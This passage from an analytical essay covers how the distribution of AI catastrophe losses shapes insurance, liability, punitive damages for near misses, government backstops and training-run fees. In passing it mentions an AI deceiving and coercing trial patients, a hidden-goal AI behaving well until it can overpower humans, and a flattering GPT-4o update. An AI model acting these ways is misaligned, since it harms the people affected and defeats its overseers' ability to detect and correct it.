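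$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)(K_b - W_b) + P_x(K_x - K_b) + (1-P_x)(W_x - W_b)$$

The last term is the benefit of making catastrophes less bad. For B it is 0.2 × (0 − (−15)) = 3, which accounts for the whole gain over the baseline.

The badness of suffering may also have no limit, even if value has an upper one. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain. A decision-maker could use a technology that would either end this civilisation painlessly or make it ten times as large. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (They give the condition as below 0.1, which is the right limit for the chance of the larger civilisation.) Intuitively, a utopia that grew tenfold would be far less than ten times as good.

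If value has no floor but has a ceiling so low that one happy solar system comes close to it, then filling all 10²² accessible star systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a 1 in 10²² chance of that would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and people following this view might try to cause extinction. Most people would treat that as a reason to reject the view, or at least to distrust calculations based on such tiny probabilities.

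MacAskill's weighting is less extreme. He estimates that suffering deserves roughly four to ten times as much weight as happiness. At a weight of ten, a 1% chance of the worst future still cancels out a 10% chance of an equally intense good one. He nevertheless suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing terrible ones. He expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create suffering on that scale, and he sees few practical ways to reduce s-risk, though he is far from certain.

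## What can insurance cover under each shape?

Insurers can cover very large losses if they limit what each policy pays and if the losses seldom affect many customers at once. Some heavy-tailed harm from AI meets those conditions, but near-total loss does not, and it might leave nobody to pay or collect a claim. Legal scholars have therefore proposed ways to make developers pay for the risk of such a disaster before it happens.

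### Pricing a layer

Several insurers usually divide a very large loss into layers, and each pays only the part between its layer's lower and upper limits. If a layer runs from $100 million to $1 billion, its insurer pays nothing on a loss of $80 million, $200 million on a loss of $300 million, and $900 million on any loss of $1 billion or more.

To price a layer, the insurer adds up the exceedance probability across it, just as adding it up over every possible death gave expected deaths. For a layer from a to b,

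$$\text{expected payout} = \int_a^b S(x)\,dx$$

Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of an AI-related loss above $1 million. The next table shows the price of covering the layer of losses from $100 million to $1 billion under two power laws and under a bimodal distribution with a 1% yearly chance of total loss.

| Distribution | Chance that the layer pays anything | Chance that it pays in full | Expected payout per year |
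|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 316,000 | $14,000 |
| Power law, α = 0.8 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 2,500 | $735,000 |
| Bimodal, 1% chance of total loss | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | $9 million, nominally |

The two power laws give the same chance of a loss above $1 million, but the layer costs 54 times as much under the heavier tail. Claims data could in principle show which exponent is right. After 25 claims above $1 million, an insurer could estimate α with a standard error of about 20%, enough to tell 0.8 from 1.5. The insurer would still have to assume that the same power law continues to losses a thousand times as large, and that AI systems had not changed while the claims came in. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so old claims soon become a poor guide to new losses.

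### When pooling works and when it fails

A premium has to cover more than the expected payout, because the insurer must keep enough money available to pay a large claim. Suppose investors want an extra 5% a year on money they put at risk. An insurer that sold only this layer and held the full $900 million would need $45 million a year for its investors, about 60 times the expected payout at an α of 0.8.

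Pooling lowers the premium if the companies' losses are independent. If the insurer sells 100 such layers, $1.8 billion, or $18 million a policy, is then enough to pay every claim in more than 99.7% of years, and the premium falls to about $1.6 million. But if one fault can trigger all 100 policies at once, the insurer needs $90 billion, and the premium goes back up to about $46 million.

The upper limit on each policy matters as much as independence. Without limits, pooling makes things worse when α is below 1. Suppose n companies with independent losses share the total bill equally. Each company's share exceeds some large amount x only if the total exceeds nx. In a heavy tail, a total that large almost always comes from one enormous loss, and any of the n companies could be the one that has it, so

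$$P(\text{share} > x) \approx n\,S(nx) = n^{1-\alpha}\,S(x)$$

If 100 companies share their losses equally, each company's chance of a ruinous bill falls to a tenth when the tail exponent α is 1.5, but rises 2.5 times when α is 0.8. It rises because each company takes on a hundredth of the losses from 99 other possible disasters, and with a tail this heavy, that share of a single disaster is often still large enough to ruin it.

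*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that the average of independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean is more likely than a single such loss to exceed every threshold, not only large ones. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) shows that, as a result, market participants who face such losses gain nothing from sharing them and can be expected to keep their own. Participants with finite-mean losses choose to share.

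Real losses have a cap, so their mean is finite and a large enough insurance pool would eventually cover them. But the pool would need to include many separate world economies to cover a disaster on the scale of the world economy.

### Cover for total loss

Pooling doesn't help with the upper cluster of a bimodal distribution, because total loss hits every policyholder in the same year. The $9 million in the table is calculated correctly (1% of $900 million), but the insurer would have to pay out only when there might be no insurer, court or claimant left. A buyer who wanted the policy for its payouts should therefore pay nothing for cover against extinction.

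Disasters just below the cap are not much easier to insure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the spare capital of American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion. That would pay about 1,200 full claims on the example layer if insurers had no other claims that year. He also finds that no single company has assembled more than about $20 billion of cover, and treats this as the limit of what is commercially insurable.

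How much that limit matters depends on the shape of the distribution. To compare the same three distributions, we cap losses at the world's total wealth, again taken as $500 trillion, and assume insurance pays the first $20 billion of any loss.

| Distribution | Expected loss per year | Share within the first $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.5 | $300,000 | 99.5% |
| Power law, α = 0.8 | $27 million | 12% |
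| Bimodal, 1% chance of total loss | $5 trillion | 0.004% |

If the tail exponent α is 1.5, ordinary insurance covers nearly all of the harm. If α is 0.8, it covers only an eighth, though insurers could still profit from policies with low limits. A thriving market in AI insurance would therefore not be evidence that the worst risks are small.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

The same gap weakens liability law, because a developer that can't be made to pay for the worst outcomes (lawyers call it "judgment-proof") has too little reason to prevent them.

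Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which frontier AI companies would together pay the damages that a bankrupt developer can't. Each company would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which regulators might estimate from computing power and revenue. This would give the companies a reason to police each other. But raising the available money from $20 billion to $200 billion would increase the covered share in the α = 0.8 example only from 12% to 20%.

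Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, because no court could deal with it afterwards. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he proposes strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, so victims would not have to prove negligence. When an AI system caused a harm small enough to compensate, courts would add punitive damages for the much larger disaster it might have caused.

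His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was aligned, and was lucky that the fault showed up in a survivable way. If training and releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer should pay a total of one millionth of the cost of human extinction, spread across such cases.

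*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for one plaintiff's share, D:

$$D = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. C_P is the harm to this plaintiff, and C_T is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. E_P is 1 if halving the injury would halve the risk, and 0.2 if it would cut the risk by 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

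At $10 million per life, the extinction of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. Even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction therefore has an expected cost of $80 billion, four times the most that commercial insurers would cover. A patient who suffered 1% of the compensable harm would receive $800 million in punitive damages if E_P and E_A were equal, or $160 million if E_P were 0.2 and E_A were 1.

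### Do near misses share causes with the disaster?

Weil's scheme requires that near misses happen, and that preventing them also prevents the catastrophe. A heavy tail from a single process satisfies both. With an α of 0.8, there are about 2,800 losses above $1 million for every loss above $20 billion. If the large losses are small ones that kept growing, better monitoring and faster containment reduce both. A developer that expects to pay for near misses then has a good reason to invest in monitoring and containment.

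Under a bimodal distribution, what insurance can cover depends on what an AI system does before it can defeat humanity. If it behaves well until then, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, no plaintiff ever has a case. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that his mechanism would not work where warning shots are unlikely, and that developers would then have too little incentive to reduce the risk.

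The scheme also weakens gradually as near misses become rarer. Weil defines C_T as an expected harm, but he suggests that juries estimate it from the harm the system has actually done. Under that method, the awards add up to N only if a near miss occurs. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems ever causes one, the developer of a system with an $80 billion risk expects to pay $8 billion. Juries could restore the incentive by using the true expected harm, but the award in that one case would rise to $800 billion. If one system in a hundred caused a near miss, the award would have to be $8 trillion, which would bankrupt the developer without deterring anyone in proportion to the risk.

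Even visible failures might not share their causes with a catastrophe. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests in 2026 seem to suit Weil's damages, since they did little harm and revealed serious recklessness. But training the models to check whether their targets were real might not reduce the risk from a later system with hidden goals. E_P would then be low, and a court that set it high would be charging the developer for a risk that the fault did not contribute to.

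A related worry, raised in the discussion of Weil's summary, is that companies might simply get rid of the small incidents. Weil agrees that liability could push them to eliminate these warning shots without doing much to prevent a catastrophe, so he wants courts to give E_P heavy weight. But somebody still has to estimate E_P for a kind of disaster that has never happened. A bad estimate would be especially harmful if harm is bimodal, because removing the warnings would leave the upper cluster in place and make it harder to see.

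Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to the scheme:

1. It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process.
2. Harms that correlate with uninsurable risks may be hard to find.
3. Courts would estimate the correlations inconsistently and without much of the relevant information.
4. Developers would receive such a noisy signal that they might invest in lawyers instead of safety.

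Weil concedes that American courts currently reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and that no precedent bases them on harm that never occurred, so he thinks legislation is the more likely route. He answers the objection about estimation in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, arguing that any programme to reduce AI risk, whether through regulation, subsidies or philanthropy, depends at least implicitly on an estimate of that risk. This is a fair answer to critics who prefer another policy that needs the same estimate. It is weaker against the third objection, because juries would make many estimates, while a regulator could make one for the whole industry.

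Other critics accept liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to three scholars who hold this view.

Weil's own remedy for rare warning shots is compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as a system's dangerous capabilities increase. The framework advertised for his February 2026 talk still included it (Harvard College, 2026). Developers would have to persuade the insurer, a more cautious party, before training or releasing a system. This would help if developers underestimated how often near misses occur, but not if near misses really were rare, because the insurer would then expect few claims and charge little. The insurer, like the developer, would also never pay for extinction.

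### Nuclear and terrorism backstops

Governments have often paid for disasters that were too large for insurers but small enough for a state to survive. The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, divides the cost of an accident into three layers. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about another $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Because their share was limited, insurers were confident enough to enter the market, and electricity companies could get the cover they needed to build plants.

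Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that AI poses a similarly heavy-tailed risk and that lawmakers should copy the clear liability and compulsory insurance that made operators safer under this system. Insurers with money at stake would then study the risk and demand precautions. He doesn't expect this to replace regulation.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) objects that a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm. The government pays for losses above the cap, and how much it pays depends on how heavy the tail is. If AI losses followed the power laws in the earlier example and private payers covered the first $13.5 billion, the government would bear 0.6% of the expected loss if the exponent α were 1.5 and 89% if it were 0.8. A legislature that misjudged the exponent could take on most of the risk while thinking its guarantee was cheap.

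The terrorism backstop began as an emergency measure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers had excluded terrorism from their policies, and borrowers could no longer meet the insurance terms of their bank loans. Airlines grounded planes and developers stopped major construction projects. The federal government then promised to share future losses, and insurers began covering terrorism again. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks destroyed about $42 billion of property in 2026 dollars, out of total economic losses of around $150 billion. They regard the terrorism programme as a plain subsidy, unlike the nuclear one, and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

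Both precedents suit a heavy tail, in which many disasters are too big for insurers but few threaten the state. They offer little protection if harm is bimodal, with an upper cluster of near-total losses. Trout, who proposes a government insurer, notes that governments couldn't be made to pay for an existential catastrophe either.

### Trout's fee on training runs

That proposal would make the state the insurer of last resort. Developers would pay an indemnity fee in advance for each training run above some threshold of computing power, and the fee would depend on the estimated risk. Trout contrasts this with the old fees for nuclear plants, which officials set by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Operators could lower those fees only by building a smaller plant, so the fees gave them no reason to run their plants more carefully.

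A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster and take the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including developers. Trout wants to pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts how others will answer, and the payments favour answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Under the method's assumptions, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. Developers have a motive to understate the risk, so the agency could leave out a company's own answers when it calculates that company's fee. The fees would help fund safety research, with the largest top-ups going to projects that many developers support.

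Unlike a payout, the fee works whether harm is bimodal or heavy-tailed, because developers pay it before any catastrophe. For an extinction risk, it is in effect a tax on danger, as Trout says. But the fee is hard to set. If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million risk gives a fee of $80 billion, and a 1% risk gives $800 trillion, which is more than the world's total wealth. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of ten, so the choice of experts would determine whether developers could afford the fee or would in effect be banned.

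Under a heavy tail, officials could correct the experts' estimates over time by comparing them with the record of smaller disasters. They couldn't do this under a bimodal distribution, and the truth serum can't correct a mistake that the experts share.

### Imaginary disasters for real underwriters

The terrorism programme also produced a way to study losses that have never happened. Each year the US government asks insurers for data, and in 2024 it asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack in Atlanta, including property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical claims. In the scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes downtown at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium-137, which the wind carries about ten kilometres to the north-east.

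*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this routinely for AI. One group would write detailed disaster scenarios, a separate group of underwriters would give each a probability and a range of losses, and decision-makers would combine the results. The process would then repeat. The paper divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Each round would turn some unimagined catastrophes into imagined ones, which underwriters can price.

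Their starting point is a standard insurance model of the total loss X up to time t:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

In the model, N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t and Z_i is the loss from the i-th disaster. The simplest version assumes that losses are independent and follow an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed. Carpenter and colleagues extend the model, but they stress that even the basic version is useless to anyone who can't specify the possible losses.

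This method could supply the missing forecasts for the middle of the exceedance curve, such as the chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people. But if the writers described only ordinary cyberattacks and AI takeovers, the underwriters' estimates would form a bimodal distribution whatever they believed about other disasters. To avoid this, the writers would need to cover each range of losses, and the underwriters would need to estimate the probability of disasters that nobody had described.

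### Exclusions and low limits in 2026

Most insurers are removing AI from their policies. Much of the existing cover is accidental, because ordinary policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability often don't mention AI and so may cover it by default. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" in this way, and nobody had priced it.

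In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risk. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most customers had not checked whether they were still covered.

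People who sell insurance or advise on it have criticised the trend towards excluding AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Erin Kenneally said insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her company aims to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI, so she has a commercial interest in this gap in cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026) argues that government intervention could help build a strong market.

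A few specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover for problems such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright claims. Trout and colleagues found that these policies have limits of up to $50 million, high prices and narrow terms. The example layer begins at $100 million, so even the largest of these policies would not reach it.

Low limits make sense for an insurer that doesn't know the tail exponent α. If there is a 10% chance of a loss above $1 million, the expected payout on the first $50 million is about $270,000 when α is 1.5 and $690,000 when it is 0.8. An insurer that assumes one of these values when the other is correct would misprice this coverage by a factor of 2.6, compared with a factor of 54 for the layer above $100 million.

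Existing policies can't be relied on to cover the largest losses. Trout (2025) writes that they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

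### Correlated losses

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) judges AI cover by long-standing tests of insurability, including whether losses happen at random and whether the largest possible loss is bounded. An insurer can meet the second test for a single policy by limiting the payout. Across all its policies, the sum of those limits is a useful bound only if the policies don't all pay out at once.

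Trout and colleagues, who include staff from the insurers QBE and Generali, treat losses that hit many policyholders at once as one of the main obstacles to insuring AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of business use, so a flaw in one model could affect thousands of policyholders. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering to everyone who used it, and withdrew it about a week later. Computing is also concentrated, with three cloud companies providing about 60% of it. A single court ruling could raise the cost of claims across the whole market, and interactions between AI agents might spread failures from one company to another.

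Many software developers reduce the danger of this concentration by keeping a second company's model ready as a backup, and the industry replaces its systems so fast that a hidden flaw may not last long. No correlated failure has yet caused a major insured loss. Insurers still rely on low coverage limits, and Trout and colleagues advise them for now to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model.

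Such an exclusion leaves shared losses with the customers, which makes the remaining losses more independent and therefore easier to pool. But it is hard to enforce. When a customer's AI agent gives a client false financial advice, the fault may lie in the model, the customer's data or the customer's instructions. Without detailed logs, the insurer and the customer cannot determine which.

### Proposals in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*

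Trout and colleagues think that if insurers cooperated, they could offer large companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sets a commercial standard for AI agents and would benefit from a larger market. Much of the plan is shared infrastructure, including an incident database, standard policy wording and technical audits. Premiums would depend on a system's test results, how much a company uses it, and past claims.

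Some of the proposals would reduce the tail as well as measure it. Insurers could map which customers depend on the same models and cloud services, and estimate the losses if one failed. They could also fund circuit breakers to slow networks of AI agents when harmful behaviour began to spread, and firewalls to stop malicious instructions from passing between companies. If harm is heavy-tailed, the benefit would compound, as it does for any precaution that slows the growth of harm at every size.

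Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. For larger disasters they suggest exploring special liability rules, a government backstop, a mutual insurer and catastrophe bonds.

AI developers would own the mutual and insure each other against catastrophes. American nuclear operators set one up after the Three Mile Island accident, and it backs an industry body that inspects plants and shares data on incidents. In his 2025 article, Trout argues that developers won't create such an insurer without a legal requirement, and that the requirement should cover only catastrophes. The mutual would spread risk poorly, because it would have only a handful of members, whose models might share the same faults. Its value would come from members inspecting each other, which they would have reason to do because one developer's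 accident would cost them all money. Trout hopes that preventing insurable catastrophes would also prevent existential ones, to the extent that the two are correlated. Weil's damages depend on the same condition.

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors, who receive high interest but lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster happens. The money is held in a trust from the start, so it is available even if the insurer fails. These bonds make up only about 0.5% of the market for cyber cover, partly because tying up the full amount is expensive. Some people hope to learn from the bonds' prices what investors privately believe about the worst AI risks. This could work for a $100 billion disaster but not for extinction, because an investor who expects everyone to die loses nothing extra by holding the bond and so has no reason to demand higher interest.
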